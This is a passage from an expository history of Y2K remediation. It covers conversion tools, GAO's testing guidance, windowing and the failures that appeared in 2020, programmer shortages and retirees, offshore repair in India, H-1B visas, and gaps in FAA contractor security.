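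Cap Gemini, for example, built a tool called ARCdrive for its own conversions. Staff listed the customer's naming habits in a spreadsheet, along with the repair they wanted for each kind of date. The tool analyzed the code and gave every shared field a likely type and a certainty score. Someone who knew the application then confirmed or corrected the results, and the tool made all the changes automatically. If the customer's programmers had altered the original code in the meantime, the factory could rerun the whole conversion. Customers needed this because they could not stop maintaining their systems for months while someone repaired a copy.

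Factories could do much of the analysis and correction remotely, sometimes in another country, but the customer had to do most of the testing. Only the customer had the full set of connected systems and the people who knew what the results should be. Young also found that outsourcing worked well only when a company could supply clean and complete documentation. Companies without such documentation had to take their own experts off other projects.

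### GAO's testing sequence

GAO issued a separate testing guide for federal agencies, first as a draft in June 1998 and then in final form that November. It sets out five levels, shown here with the insurer as an example.

| Level | What staff do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Arrange the test facility, people, tools and schedule | Set up a separate computer with its clock at 31 December 1999 |
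| Software unit testing | Test one program or module | Check that a policy expiring in 2001 stays in force |
| Software integration testing | Test related modules together | Check that the renewal notice carries the same expiry date |
| System acceptance testing | Test the complete system in its intended setting | Run a copy of the real policy file through January 2000 |
| End-to-end testing | Test all the systems behind one activity, including partners' systems | Follow a premium from the customer's bank to the policy record |

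The test facility had to be separate because moving the clock forward on the live system could do damage. The insurer's program might start canceling customers' policies, for example. In its 1997 guide, GAO recommended an isolated facility with enough storage for large test databases and several versions of each program. For sites without a spare machine, IBM sold mainframe software that intercepted a program's request for the date and supplied a future one. Some of the operating software on the test machines was itself not yet ready for 2000, which made failures harder to trace.

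For unit tests, van Deursen and colleagues recommended 29 February 2000, dates on both sides of the rollover and, for windowed code, the years just before, at and just after the pivot. With a pivot of 30, entering 29, 30 and 31 should give 2029, 1930 and 1931. They also recommended running the original and repaired programs on the same data and comparing the output. Any difference the date repair did not explain was probably a new fault. For dates after 1999, however, the original program's output was often wrong, and few databases contained such dates, so someone had to work out the correct answers by hand.

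GAO described acceptance testing at the Customs Service as running the full set of application programs on the intended machines and operating software. Customs completed these tests for its five mission-critical systems before it finished end-to-end tests, which also covered telecommunications.

End-to-end tests followed an activity across organizational boundaries. GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999) gives the example of a soldier ordering ammunition from a forward depot, which could involve supply, transport, reordering and procurement systems. The North American Aerospace Defense Command identified 65 systems it needed to warn of an attack and assess it, and tested them as a group. In June 1999 the Defense Department still had hundreds of such tests planned or under way, and 245 of its 2,038 mission-critical systems were not ready, including some needed for the tests.

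Some contractors doubted that agencies had time for the full sequence. Nextgov's *GAO circulates draft Y2K testing guide* (1998) quoted Nancy Peters, who sold Y2K services for the contractor CACI, as saying agencies needed "innovative shortcuts". Rona Stillman, GAO's chief scientist for computers, compared the work to "sweeping the freeway with a toothbrush".

### The share of effort and the new faults

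Most estimates put testing at about half the work. In 1997, Smith and colleagues forecast that it would take at least 50 percent, van Deursen and colleagues up to 50 percent, and GAO more than half of an agency's Y2K resources. Looking back in 2000, Young put the share at 50 to as much as 80 percent. Young's figure is better evidence because it comes from finished projects, but it is a manager's summary rather than a tally of hours.

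The higher share is plausible because teams also tested systems they had not repaired. Young's teams and colleagues had to check virtually everything, in case they had missed a date, and schedule further tests with every client and outside partner. The software cost analyst Capers Jones, whom van Deursen and colleagues cited, estimated that testing the repairs would account for 10 to 30 percent of the total cost and retesting the organization's other software another 20 to 50 percent.

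There are far fewer measurements of how often repairs introduced new faults. In April 1997 Smith and colleagues found little actual data on Y2K testing, because few organizations had finished a project or published results. GAO's figure of 80 to 90 percent for errors caught by formal testing was for software in general and does not measure how many errors the repairs created.

Even a low rate of mistakes could matter. Suppose programmers change 100,000 lines in a million-line system and, to use an invented rate, make one mistake per thousand changed lines. They introduce 100 new faults. If testing catches 80 to 90 of them, 10 to 20 remain when the system goes back into use. The failed file transfer at Oak Ridge was also a fault introduced by repairs, since it arose only after part of the system had switched to four-digit years.

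Automatic conversion could reduce careless mistakes, but an error in one of its rules would appear wherever the tool applied that rule. Van Deursen and colleagues therefore wanted vendors to publish their rules for experts to check. The rules were unavailable for most of the tools they examined.

### The debt that windowing left

A fixed window works until the calendar reaches its pivot year. A system with a pivot of 20 would work through 2019, then read the two-digit year 20 as 1920. Joho the Blog's *Y2K's 1% solution* (2020) cites an estimate from the magazine New Scientist that 80 percent of Y2K repairs used windowing. The figure would be hard to verify because most of the repairs were in private companies' code, but it fits the preference for windowing in the late 1990s.

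Some systems failed on 1 January 2020. In Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020), the programmer Jef Poskanzer described systems that read 00 to 19 as the 2000s and 20 to 99 as the 1900s, so they treated the new year as 1920. Bill Bennett's *Y2K bug has a 2020 echo* cited New Scientist's report of trouble with parking meters, cash registers and a wrestling video game. Slashdot's *This Year's Y2K20 Bug Came Directly From 'A Lazy Fix'* (2020), which also drew on New Scientist, reported that the game, WWE 2K20, stopped working at midnight. Its developers released a fix within 24 hours. Splunk, a company whose software searches computer records for errors, had found a 2020 fault in its own product in November 2019 and sent customers a fix the same week.

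These cases are weaker evidence than the headlines suggested that repairs from the 1990s caused the failures. WWE 2K20 came out in 2019 and Splunk was founded in 2003, so neither product had been patched for the 2000 rollover. Their programmers may have reused older code or taken the same shortcut again. The cause of New York's parking meter failure is also uncertain. According to Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all*, the city's transport department said the credit card software "was configured to end" at the start of 2020. That could equally describe a pivot year or an expiry date that somebody had set and forgotten.

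Later pivot years have not yet arrived. A system still running on dates shifted by 28 years cannot represent years after 2027, and a fixed pivot of 30 works only through 2029. Programs that look ahead reach the limit sooner, as they did before 2000. Starting in 2025, a five-year forecast with a pivot of 30 would read 2030 as 1930.

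## Retirees, trainees and the competition for programmers at home

Most of the people who repaired federal date code already worked for the government. Route Fifty's *2000 workers deserve vacation from the leave laws* (1999) reported that agencies had put thousands of computer specialists on Y2K work, and that nearly all the people they drafted, including former COBOL programmers, were long-term employees. Many agencies banned leave for Y2K staff in the second half of 1999. Employees could carry only 240 hours of annual leave into 2000, so some stood to lose vacation they had earned.

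Employers who needed more programmers hired them from other employers, brought them in through contractors, called back retirees or trained beginners. Some also used foreign programmers, either abroad or on temporary visas.

### Holding on to staff

Losing a programmer could badly set back a Y2K project, because that person might be the only one who understood a poorly documented system. BankBoston, which had a Y2K team of 40, lost seven Y2K workers to another company in one year, according to American Banker's *Bonus-Waving Employers Besiege Year-2000 Techies*. The bank responded with retention bonuses tied mainly to finishing the job.

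*Programmers in the Driver's Seat* (DeBare, 1998) reported that Prudential Securities promised $30,000 to Y2K workers who stayed until 31 January 2000. Systems analysts on Y2K projects often started at $40,000 to $60,000, so the bonus was worth at least half a year's starting pay. Most bonuses were probably much smaller. Springfield Business Journal described a survey by the consulting firm Mercer of 283 newly hired Y2K employees at ten large consulting firms in early 1998. Where these firms offered bonuses for staying, the average was 8 percent of base salary, or $4,000 on a $50,000 salary.

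Pay for Y2K programmers rose from about $40 to about $60 an hour, well below the $100 or more that some observers had predicted. A few people got much larger raises, including one bank's Y2K project manager, who left after 21 years for a firm that offered two and a half times the salary.

When a programmer moved from a bank to a consulting firm, the country gained no programmers, and the bank lost someone who knew its code. Retention bonuses at least kept that knowledge in place. Competition also raised costs for employers that had largely completed their conversions, such as Boston Mutual Life Insurance, which raised the salaries of most of its 15 programmers to keep the team together.

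Contractors drew on the same pool of people. Nextgov's *Integrators shore up work forces for Year 2000 projects* reported that Unisys, which repaired systems for federal agencies, filled gaps in its staff through consulting firms. One of them, MindBank, kept a database of 30,000 freelancers and received requests for 20 or 30 people at a time. Nancy Peters of CACI, the contractor who had wanted shortcuts in testing, said that agencies could not match commercial pay and would have to settle for less experienced programmers, though she had a commercial interest in saying so. GTE's information systems division said it had enough staff for the moment but expected that to change once agencies began testing.

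### What agencies told GAO

In October 1998 GAO reported on whether federal agencies could find the staff they needed. Since January, OMB had required the large agencies to describe any trouble hiring or keeping skilled people. GAO read the progress reports that 24 large agencies filed in February, May and August, and those from 40 of 41 small agencies and other entities. It telephoned agencies whose reports did not mention staffing and those that no longer reported a problem.

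Thirteen of the 24 large agencies and 10 of the 41 small ones had concerns. Of these, four large agencies and three small ones raised their concerns only in discussions with GAO, not in their latest reports.

Programmers were the hardest staff to find. The Justice Department lacked COBOL programmers, and the Environmental Protection Agency needed people who knew PL/I, another language from the 1960s. Several agencies said contractors were charging more because they had to raise their employees' pay. The Neighborhood Reinvestment Corporation settled for contractors with fewer skills than it needed because fully qualified ones generally cost too much.

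GAO did not check what agencies told it, and it described their comments as largely anecdotal. The count also combines different kinds of complaint. The State Department reported severe shortages in systems support, while the Interior Department was worried about possible retirements. Only four agencies named specific projects delayed by staffing problems, for a total of six projects. Counting agencies also gives the smallest the same weight as the largest. The Defense Department, which would have most of the government's unfinished mission-critical systems in May 1999, reported no staffing problem.

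The Farm Service Agency gave GAO one of the few hard numbers on staff losses. It had lost 28 of its 403 information technology staff, or 7 percent, in six months. At that rate it would lose about 14 percent in a year, slightly less than the turnover in several private industries. A study by the Computing Research Association, which represents computing researchers in universities and industry, cites annual turnover of 15 to 19 percent for software workers in insurance, telecommunications and several other industries. The agency may have had more trouble than private employers in replacing the people it lost, but its figure covers only departures.

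### Changes to federal pay and pensions

When retired civil servants returned to government, it normally deducted their pensions from their new salaries. For retired regular military officers, it reduced the pension instead. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, could waive these rules in unusual circumstances. In *Staffing to Resolve the Year 2000 Computer Conversion*, a memo to agency heads dated 30 March, Lachance (1998) declared that Y2K qualified as such a circumstance.

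An agency had to ask OPM for authority and then approve each retiree individually, because the law did not allow a blanket waiver. OPM promised to answer requests by the next business day. The job had to be temporary, computer-related and part of the Y2K conversion. The initial waivers ran until 31 March 2000 at the latest.

The memo also encouraged agencies to relax a limit on premium pay, the extra money for overtime, nights, Sundays and holidays. Normally an employee's basic and premium pay in any two weeks could not exceed two weeks' pay at the top of the General Schedule, the main federal salary scale. Agency heads could declare Y2K work an emergency and apply the limit to the whole year instead. Suppose the two-week limit were $4,000, and a programmer with basic pay of $2,500 worked $2,000 worth of overtime. The programmer would receive $4,000 under the normal rule but the full $4,500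 under the annual rule, as long as the year's total stayed within 26 × $4,000 = $104,000.

Agencies could already pay a retention allowance of up to 25 percent of basic pay to an individual who had essential skills and would otherwise probably leave. In June 1998 OPM let them pay allowances of up to 10 percent, or up to 25 percent with its approval, to whole groups such as computer programmers. That month it also let agencies that were cutting staff exclude critical Y2K positions from early retirement offers.

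The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) paid its Y2K programmers an extra 10 percent, according to Nextgov's *New rules address Y2K worker shortage* (1998). Government Executive (1998) reported that the IRS also negotiated a package with its employees' union that included promotions, assurances of job security and $3 million more for training. The agency had 90,000 software applications and could not readily replace the programmers who knew them.

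In October 1998, GAO could not yet tell whether the new rules were working. Nobody was checking each agency to see which shortages were serious and whether the rules could solve them. A council of agencies' chief information officers was studying the federal technology workforce, but it did not plan to finish until after November, which GAO thought might be too late.

### How many retirees came back

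Newspaper reporters liked the story of the retired programmer who returned to repair date code. Its best-known promoter was Bill Payson, who was in his seventies and ran a job databank in California for computer professionals over 50. Rendon, in *Polis Report*, described Payson in August 1997 as predicting that programmers whom employers had pushed into early retirement would soon be in great demand. The databank, Senior Staff 2000, grew to more than 10,000 names.

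American Banker reported, probably in the first half of 1998, that employers had hired about 100 people from the list, or 1 percent of those on it. Payson said he was surprised that more companies had not used it. The number of hires may have increased later, but most of the other figures in circulation were not counts of hires.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 100,000 | American software workers who had retired, many of them early, by 1998 |
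| More than 10,000 | Names in Senior Staff's databank |
| About 100 | People employers had hired from the databank |
| At least 365 | Posts that eight or more federal agencies wanted to fill with retirees in May 1998 |
| 200 | Retirees the IRS invited to apply for a few dozen posts |
| 11 | Executive departments with waivers by August 1998 |

The federal posts and the IRS invitations come from Nextgov's *Retired programmers lured back by Y2K work* (1998). Even if agencies had filled all 365 posts, these figures would account for fewer than 500 returning retirees. The actual total must be higher, since more agencies obtained waivers over the summer and many retirees found private work without Payson's help. DeBare interviewed one of them, a 72-year-old COBOL programmer who left semiretirement to join a Y2K firm in San Jose. But nothing suggests that retirees made up a large share of the workforce.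 The passage on waivers in OPM's *FY 1999 Performance Report* explains that they made rehiring easier but doesn't give the number of people rehired. Koskinen, of the President's Council, had said at the start that he did not expect thousands to return.

Payson told Nextgov that the people on his list wanted to work part time from home, while most employers wanted them full time and on site. Only a third wanted work for the money, so higher pay would not have attracted many of the rest. Datamation reported that older programmers tended to live in warm places such as Miami and Phoenix, while many of the jobs were in cities such as Chicago and Minneapolis. One programmer accepted less than half the usual rate from a company that would work around his schedule.

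A similar gap appeared in 2020, when American states needed help with overloaded computer systems during the pandemic. According to Next Avenue's *Older Coders Answer the Call to Help*, more than 5,000 people volunteered through U.S. Digital Response, which had placed 200 of them, or at most 4 percent.

The retirees who did return to government often went back to systems they already knew. Thomas Copfler, 57, had retired from the Agriculture Department's National Finance Center in New Orleans, which processed pay for 450,000 federal employees. He came back after about six months for $71,000 a year on top of his full pension. The manager of the center's Y2K repairs, who had worked with him for 26 years, said Copfler had built many of its applications. A new COBOL programmer would have had to learn those applications from the code.

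Route Fifty's *Call it a comeback for 2000 crackerjack* (1998) profiled Kathryn Guion, who had taken early retirement in 1995 and returned to manage the testing of repaired mainframe code. She worked at the same center and had the same boss as Copfler, so two of the most detailed press accounts describe a single office. Guion had also been coming back for a few months each year at reduced pay, and the waiver turned this seasonal work into a full-time job.

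Some retirees who returned to government would only have moved from one Y2K project to another. Richard Fidler, a federal retiree, was repairing date code for the insurer GEICO when he heard about the waivers. He told Nextgov that he would seriously consider going back to government, where salary and pension together might double his income.

### Beginners and short courses

Keane, a Boston consulting firm, trained 500 entry-level programmers in 1996, many of them former liberal arts majors. The firm started early enough for them to gain experience on real code before the busiest period.

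By 1998 it was getting late to train people from scratch. Capers Jones, a software cost analyst, estimated in an April 1998 paper on staff shortages that retraining engineers from other fields to write software would take from six months to more than eighteen, and that they would need about another year to work at a normal standard. The paper survives in his correspondence with Bob Bemer (Jones and Bemer, 1998, *Hidden, Encoded, and Encrypted Dates*). Someone who started retraining that April would have reached this standard in October 1999 at the earliest, and a slower learner not until late 2000. Repairing dates with a good tool and a supervisor is easier than general software engineering, so Keane's beginners could probably contribute sooner than Jones's figures imply.

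Britain tried much shorter courses. In spring 1998 the government announced about £30 million to train up to 20,000 "bug-busters" to help businesses, especially small ones, prepare for 2000. Pritchard (1998) reported in *Tony Blair's millennium bug army* that experts doubted the trainees would be up to the job. By September, according to The Independent, the scheme had trained 26 people. By 16 October, 284 had started, and a minister answering in Parliament (Hansard, 1998) blamed the low numbers on the time needed to design courses and approve training providers, and on small employers who did not yet see the threat.

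Enrolment then rose quickly. In November another answer in Hansard (1998) reported that 1,547 people had finished or booked a course. By 5 March 1999, according to Hansard (1999), 24,774 had started and 22,376 had finished, which was more than the target. But a commercial bug-buster course lasted two days. That might be enough to teach a small firm's staff to list their equipment and question their suppliers, but not to repair a COBOL program. The figures also do not show how many systems the graduates fixed.

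### Whether there was a shortage

Forecasts of the number of programmers needed varied widely. DeBare cited experts who expected American Y2K work to require 300,000 to 500,000 programmers. American Banker cited industry forecasts that as many as half of three million programmers, or 1.5 million, would be needed.

In a more detailed estimate, Jones listed 17 technical occupations with 2,034,000 workers and calculated how many more people each would need to finish the Y2K work in the time remaining. The total was 293,100, or 14 percent of the existing workforce. Adding support jobs such as customer service brought it to 342,050. With Europe's conversion to the euro and the normal backlog of software projects, it reached 732,560.

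These totals are less precise than they look. Jones extrapolated the employment figures from his own clients and warned of a large margin of error. Each technical occupation's Y2K shortage is also a whole-number percentage of its workforce, such as 10 percent of 400,000 programmer/analysts or 35 percent of 125,000 testing specialists, so the 293,100 appears to be a sum of 17 rounded judgments. The breakdown by occupation may be the most useful part of the estimate, since Jones expected a proportionally larger shortage of testers than of programmers who maintained old code (12 percent).

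Jones was also measuring need, which is different from what economists usually mean by a shortage. He counted the people required to do all the work on time, whether or not any employer was offering to pay them. The Computing Research Association rejected definitions based on the workers needed to meet a social goal, and asked instead whether employers' demand exceeded supply. Jones himself thought that 700,000 jobs could not be filled and that companies would have to postpone other work. Many companies did postpone work, and *Enterprise Systems Journal*'s *Employment Outlook '99* reported in June 1999 that Y2K had displaced existing and planned projects, which regular staff would return to afterward.

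The association looked for signs of a shortage across all information technology jobs. Unemployment in 1997 was 1.6 percent or less in each of the three federal categories of computer workers, about a third of the national rate. But it had been low since 1988, long before anyone complained of a shortage, and the rate for professional specialties in general was only slightly above 2 percent.

Wages are a better test of a shortage, because employers who cannot find enough workers should raise pay. In federal data, computer workers' salaries had grown about as fast as other professionals', or only slightly faster. Private surveys showed larger increases, up to 18 percent a year in some occupations. The industry's trade group, the Information Technology Association of America (ITAA), argued that federal data left out signing bonuses and stock options. Average pay can also hide raises for experienced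 workers when many beginners join at low pay. The association concluded that the evidence pointed to either a shortage or merely a tight market, and that the available data could not show which.

ITAA's estimate of 346,000 unfilled jobs came from a telephone survey with a very low response rate. Companies with vacancies may have been more willing to answer, and ITAA was lobbying for more foreign workers. *The IT Labor Shortage* (Ellis, 2000) summarized a project on federal employment statistics that found no general shortage. Many employers still could not find the people they wanted, and some trained and experienced people could not find work. Ellis attributed this partly to employers' preference for recent graduates.

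None of these statistics isolates COBOL programmers. The Computing Research Association lacked the data to analyze occupations separately, but it considered local shortages likely and described demand for COBOL as short-term. The 50 percent rise in hourly pay, from $40 to $60, is the best sign that people with mainframe experience were scarce. It comes from a newspaper article, not a wage survey, and DeBare does not give the period it covers. Still, it fits with the bonuses, the poaching and the complaints from agencies better than with the idea that employers invented the shortage.

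The scarcity ended before the deadline. IT World Canada's *Demand still high for contract programmers* reported a study of 200 large Canadian companies that expected demand for COBOL to soften throughout 1999. In June, Enterprise Systems Journal cited a poll by a recruiting firm for users of IBM's AS/400 computers, in which a third of companies had finished their repairs or reached final testing. Datamation's *E-commerce Positions On The Rise As Demand For Y2K Skills Declines* reported the same trend from a survey of 15,000 technology workers, as companies wound down coding and testing.

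### The programmers employers passed over

Some older programmers thought employers had created the shortage. In *Too old to write code?*, Lardner (1998) interviewed Paul Peterson, 46, who had earned $65,000 a year writing software for oil refineries. Unable to get even an entry-level programming job, Peterson was managing a Radio Shack store for less than a third of his old salary. James Wick, 62, had left the profession after a series of young interviewers showed no interest in his 30 years of experience, but he returned as a contractor because of Y2K.

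Norman Matloff, a computer scientist at the University of California, Davis, argued that there was no shortage of programmers in general. He said employers typically hired only 2 to 5 percent of the programmers who applied and offered jobs to no more than a quarter of those they interviewed. Harris Miller, the president of ITAA, called Matloff's suspicions "nutty". Matloff repeated the argument in *Not a Drop to Drink* (2000), where he wrote that many of the rejected applicants would have been highly productive.

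The hiring rates are weaker evidence than Matloff thought. If every programmer applied to 20 companies and accepted one job, employers would hire 5 percent of applicants even if no programmer were unemployed. With 50 applications each, the rate would be 2 percent.

Matloff also cited census data showing 17 percent unemployment among information technology workers over 50, against about 2 percent for all professionals of that age. Datamation repeated the 17 percent figure, but it is hard to reconcile with the federal rates for the whole field, which were 1.6 percent or less. If people over 50 made up a tenth of computer workers, their unemployment alone would produce an overall rate of 1.7 percent. The two sources may have defined the workforce differently, or the census figure may rest on a small sample.

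Even so, there is other evidence that employers passed over older workers. The Computing Research Association heard from experienced electrical engineers who had trouble getting computing jobs despite relevant skills. Headhunters told Lardner that companies would leave a post empty for months rather than hire someone who needed a few weeks to learn a particular skill. Retirees' wish for part-time work cannot explain cases like Peterson's, because he was applying for ordinary jobs. But Peterson wrote business-modeling software, and another of Lardner's frustrated applicants specialized in Java, so their experience is weak evidence about the market for COBOL programmers. The rush for Y2K staff seems to have weakened employers' preference for youth in that market, at least for a while. One veteran COBOL programmer in California told DeBare that people like him had been "dirt at the bottom of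 the barrel" only a few years earlier.

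## Offshore and foreign programmers

Employers who could not find enough programmers at home could send their code abroad or bring in foreign programmers on temporary visas, and large projects often did both. *Remembering Y2K*, a public radio report by Farrell from about five years after the rollover, listed Ireland, Israel and the Philippines among the popular destinations for repair work, but India received the most.

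Farrell attributed India's skill in old programming languages to import barriers, which had made new computers unaffordable there in the 1980s. Experience on imported mainframes also contributed. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), India's largest software company, installed an imported IBM 3090 mainframe in Madras in 1987, according to a company history by Tata (2021). Its programmers therefore had years of practice on IBM mainframes before Y2K work arrived.

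### Why the work could travel

Date repair was easier to send offshore than most programming. Someone writing a new payroll system has to keep consulting the people who will use it. But a programmer who knows little about insurance and works outside the insurer's office can repair its program that canceled policies too early, given a copy of the source code and a rule, such as windowing every two-digit year with a pivot of 30. The insurer can then test the repaired version on its own records.

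F. C. Kohli, the deputy chairman of TCS, said in Outlook India's *Zero Is A Number* that the method was to define the process and set "entry and exit criteria for each task". For example, a program might enter conversion only when the customer had supplied every file it used, and leave only when it had passed its unit tests. One group could then hand a program to another group that had never seen it.

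Tata Consultancy Services did most of the analysis and all of the conversion in India, according to its sales page *Year 2000 Solutions from the Offshore Leader* (about 1996). A smaller team worked alongside the customer's staff and kept them in touch with the programmers in India. Cognizant, a New Jersey company with seven development centers in India, divided its projects similarly. Its *Form 10-K* (1999), an annual report to the stock market regulator, lists about 325 employees in North America, 65 in Europe and 1,170 in India at the end of 1998, so three-quarters of its staff were offshore. NIIT, an Indian firm little known in Europe, relied on local companies such as Logica to win customers and study their systems, and then repaired and tested the code itself.

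The time difference let Cognizant's programmers work on a customer's own mainframe while it had capacity to spare, so the customer did not have to buy much extra equipment. In winter, 9:00 a.m. in Madras is 10:30 p.m. the previous day in New York. In Jones and Bemer, Capers Jones suggested that multinational companies set up three repair centers eight time zones apart, each passing its work to the next at the end of a shift.

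TCS sent code over more than 50 satellite links running at 9.6 to 64 kilobits per second. The links were slow even then, but source code is compact. A million lines of COBOL at 80 characters each come to 640 million bits. Sending them takes a little under three hours at 64 kilobits per second and more than 18 hours at 9.6. The 512-kilobit link that TCS installed for its main Y2K center in 1997 could send them in about 20 minutes.

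### The factory at Ambattur

TCS opened that center in October 1997 at Ambattur, an industrial estate outside Madras (now Chennai). Rediff's *The time machine* (1997) reported that it would hold about 1,000 people and two large IBM mainframes and could process two million lines of code a day. TCS had more than 80 Y2K projects at the time, for customers in Europe, North America, Australia and elsewhere.

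Business Standard's *Betting On The Millennium Bug* described TCS's factory in Ambattur in March 1998. Staff worked in shifts, and specialist teams handled separate parts of the job. TCS turned down Y2K customers who would not send their code there. It also avoided hiring a thousand people for a market that would disappear in two years. It gave the labor-intensive conversion and testing to smaller firms, which supplied nearly 60 percent of the engineers on its Y2K teams.

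Two million lines a day came to 2,000 per person, but most of those lines only needed checking. If a tenth needed changing, the upper end of the range Smith and colleagues had reported, each person changed about 200 lines a day with the help of tools.

The factory seems to have run well below capacity. It opened with about 570 working days left before the deadline, enough to process more than 1.1 billion lines at its rated speed, and in March 1998 TCS expected to process almost a billion. Tata puts the final total at about 700 million. TCS may have repaired some of those lines elsewhere, because by March 1998 it had already reported 300 to 400 million, more than the factory could have handled at that speed in its first five months. A TCS executive had told Business Standard that using the factory efficiently depended on how many projects came in at any one time.

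The newspaper conservatively estimated that a billion lines would earn TCS $350 million, or 35 cents a line. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that a common estimate for the whole job was a dollar a line. The two figures are not directly comparable, since an offshore customer still had to pay for its share of the testing.

Some of TCS's rivals limited their Y2K work. Origin's Indian subsidiary kept it to 20 to 25 percent of turnover because it did not want to be left with "a rag-tag team of COBOL programmers", as its managing director put it. NIIT set a limit of 10 percent and sought no Y2K work in the United States, where it wanted to be known for newer technology. Cognizant relied much more on Y2K work, which brought in 26 percent of its revenue in 1996 and 44 percent in both 1997 and 1998.

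*Nasscom on Indian software industry*, published by domain-b, reported that Y2K work earned India $560 million in the year to March 1999. The figure comes from NASSCOM, the software industry's trade association. Tech Monitor put this at 21.1 percent of software exports. North America bought 61 percent of all Indian software exports and Europe 23 percent.

The revenue figures do not include headcounts, but if Cognizant's staff were divided in the same proportions as its revenue, about 690 of its 1,560 employees worked on Y2K. Together with the 1,000 people at Ambattur, that makes fewer than 2,000 at two of the companies that relied most heavily on Y2K work.

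### Programmers on temporary visas

Offshore projects also needed programmers at the customer's site. In the United States, many of these programmers held H-1B visas, which let employers hire foreign professionals for up to six years. At the end of 1998, about 290 of Cognizant's employees in the United States, or 94 percent, held them. Some of the programmers who came for Y2K settled in the country. Shankar Muniyappa, who told Farrell that Y2K had been "a big opening as early as 98", later ran information systems for a network of Indian entrepreneurs in Silicon Valley.

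The law allowed 65,000 new H-1B visas a year across all professions. In October 1998 Congress raised the limit to 115,000 for fiscal years 1999 and 2000. Employers had lobbied for the increase, citing ITAA's estimate of unfilled jobs. Y2K strengthened their case because the deadline was fixed and employers could not wait for colleges to produce more graduates.

Opponents, including Norman Matloff, replied that employers wanted foreign programmers because they were younger and cheaper. They also objected that visa holders could not easily change jobs and so found it harder to demand better pay. Congress made some concessions by charging employers a $500 fee to fund training and scholarships, and by requiring companies with a high proportion of H-1B staff to declare that they had tried to recruit Americans and were not displacing them.

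The higher visa limit probably made little difference to Y2K repair. It added 50,000 visas in the fiscal year that ended in September 1999. Even if every one had gone to a Y2K specialist, they would have filled only 17 percent of the extra technical posts in Jones's estimate. In April 1998, Jones had already doubted that importing programmers could solve the problem in the time left. He also warned that recruiting so many could strip several countries of programmers they needed themselves.

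### Unchecked access to code

Programmers who repaired a system could learn its weaknesses or add new ones. GAO's *Computer Security* (23 December 1999) reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let contractors' employees work on its systems without the background checks its own policy required. Foreign nationals had helped repair or test 15 of the 153 mission-critical systems that needed such work. The FAA did not know who had worked on four others, all commercial products. Two Chinese programmers, an Ethiopian, an Irish national and a Ukrainian had worked on the system that manages air traffic flow across the country.

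The FAA also hired two companies to search the source code of 20 important systems line by line for remaining date faults. One of them, Primeon, used 36 Chinese nationals to review eight systems, including the one that displays radar data to controllers. The agency sent complete copies of the code on disks, usually by express mail. Neither the FAA nor Primeon had checked the reviewers' backgrounds.

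The FAA's failure extended beyond foreign staff. Its policy covered contractors' employees of any nationality, and its Y2K office did not know about the requirement. GAO warned that agencies under severe time pressure might reduce security to speed up repairs, but the FAA seems to have failed more from ignorance than haste.

Primeon's reviewers had only copies of the code, so they could not alter the live systems. However, they could have concealed an error or sold the code to someone who wanted to attack air traffic control. Programmers who made repairs could have added unauthorized changes that were hard to detect. GAO found no tampering, but it had not looked for any. FAA officials said that five layers of protection made an intrusion extremely unlikely. GAO had not yet evaluated that claim. The FAA's records listed no repairs done abroad, although the agency did not know where several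 systems had been repaired.

Other agencies had similar gaps. GAO's *Information Security* (2000) covered 4,785 mission-critical systems at 16 agencies and found that contractors had worked on 1,980 of them. Agencies sent code or data from 319 of these systems to contractors' premises, and officials could not readily say how it was protected in transit or after it arrived. All but 24 of 579 repair contracts provided for background checks, but 42 of the 128 agency components that GAO examined did not routinely require screening of foreign nationals who changed their software.

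The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem warned in its final report that virtually every organization, in and out of government, had to varying degrees suddenly given outsiders access to systems that only trusted insiders had used before Y2K. It cited the FAA as an example and said the extent of any breach there was still unknown. It also saw some risk in how quickly organizations were breaking up their Y2K teams, since the people who now understood the systems were dispersing.

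### Whether Y2K created India's software industry

India's software industry is often said to have begun with Y2K. A Business Standard article called the work an "extended audition" for American customers and quoted a KPMG partner who considered it the start of the outsourcing era.

By the time of Y2K, Indian companies had been exporting software for more than twenty years. According to Tata, TCS began writing software for the American computer maker Burroughs in 1973, had earned more than $1 million from exports by 1976 and opened a New York sales office in 1979. In 1989 it signed a $10 million contract to build a system for settling securities trades in Switzerland. Many exports in the 1980s were "body shopping", in which a Western company listed the staff it needed and an Indian company sent them to work at the Western company's offices. Offshore work over satellite links also came before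 Y2K. The Los Angeles Times (1990) described a link between Datamatics, an Indian software firm, and AT&T in the United States.

If Y2K had created the industry, exports should have grown much faster once the repair work began and slumped when it ended. NASSCOM's figures show neither. (The table rounds the amounts and calculates some of them from the growth rates.)

| Year to March | Software exports | Growth on previous year |
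|---|---|---|
| 1995 | $485 million | 54% |
| 1996 | $734 million | 51% |
| 1997 | $1.09 billion | 48% |
| 1998 | $1.75 billion | 61% |
| 1999 | $2.65 billion | 51% |
| 2000 | $4.0 billion | 51% |
| 2001 | $6.3 billion | 58% |

India's software exports were already growing by more than half each year before most Y2K projects began. Growth rose to 61 percent in the year to March 1998, perhaps partly because of Y2K, and was still 58 percent in the year to March 2001, when the work was over. NASSCOM, the industry's trade association, had predicted that other business would replace Y2K work. According to Tech Monitor, NASSCOM forecast exports of just under $4 billion for the year to March 2000, based on e-commerce, conversion to the euro and software for running whole companies, and the industry reached that figure.

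Y2K work contributed a large part of the growth while it lasted. India's software exports rose by $900 million in the year to March 1999, and Y2K work brought in $560 million that year. Even if it had brought in nothing the year before, it would account for 62 percent of the increase, and other software exports would still have grown by 19 percent.

Cognizant depended more on Y2K work than the industry as a whole did, earning 44 percent of its revenue from it in 1998. But eWeek reported that Cognizant's revenue rose by 54 percent in 2000, to $137 million.

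A stronger argument is that Y2K helped Indian companies win customers who stayed with them. AnnaLee Saxenian, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, told Farrell that its importance was "overwhelmingly about establishing Indian companies' reputation" in the United States. Early in 2000, Business Standard quoted Dewang Mehta, NASSCOM's president, as saying that Indian firms had completed Y2K projects for more than 104 of the 500 largest American companies, and that most of these companies were now sending more work.

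Mehta, whose job was to promote the industry, cited NASSCOM's own growth forecast in CIOL's *Indian software industry grow by 52%* (2000) as proof that the industry did not depend on Y2K. But some companies had planned from the start to use Y2K work to win other business from the same customers. Syntel sold Y2K repairs only to customers it hoped would later outsource more of their computing. Cognizant told investors in early 1999 that what it learned about customers' systems during Y2K projects gave it an advantage in winning further work from them. This was plausible, since programmers who have read a bank's code line by line are well placed to maintain it.

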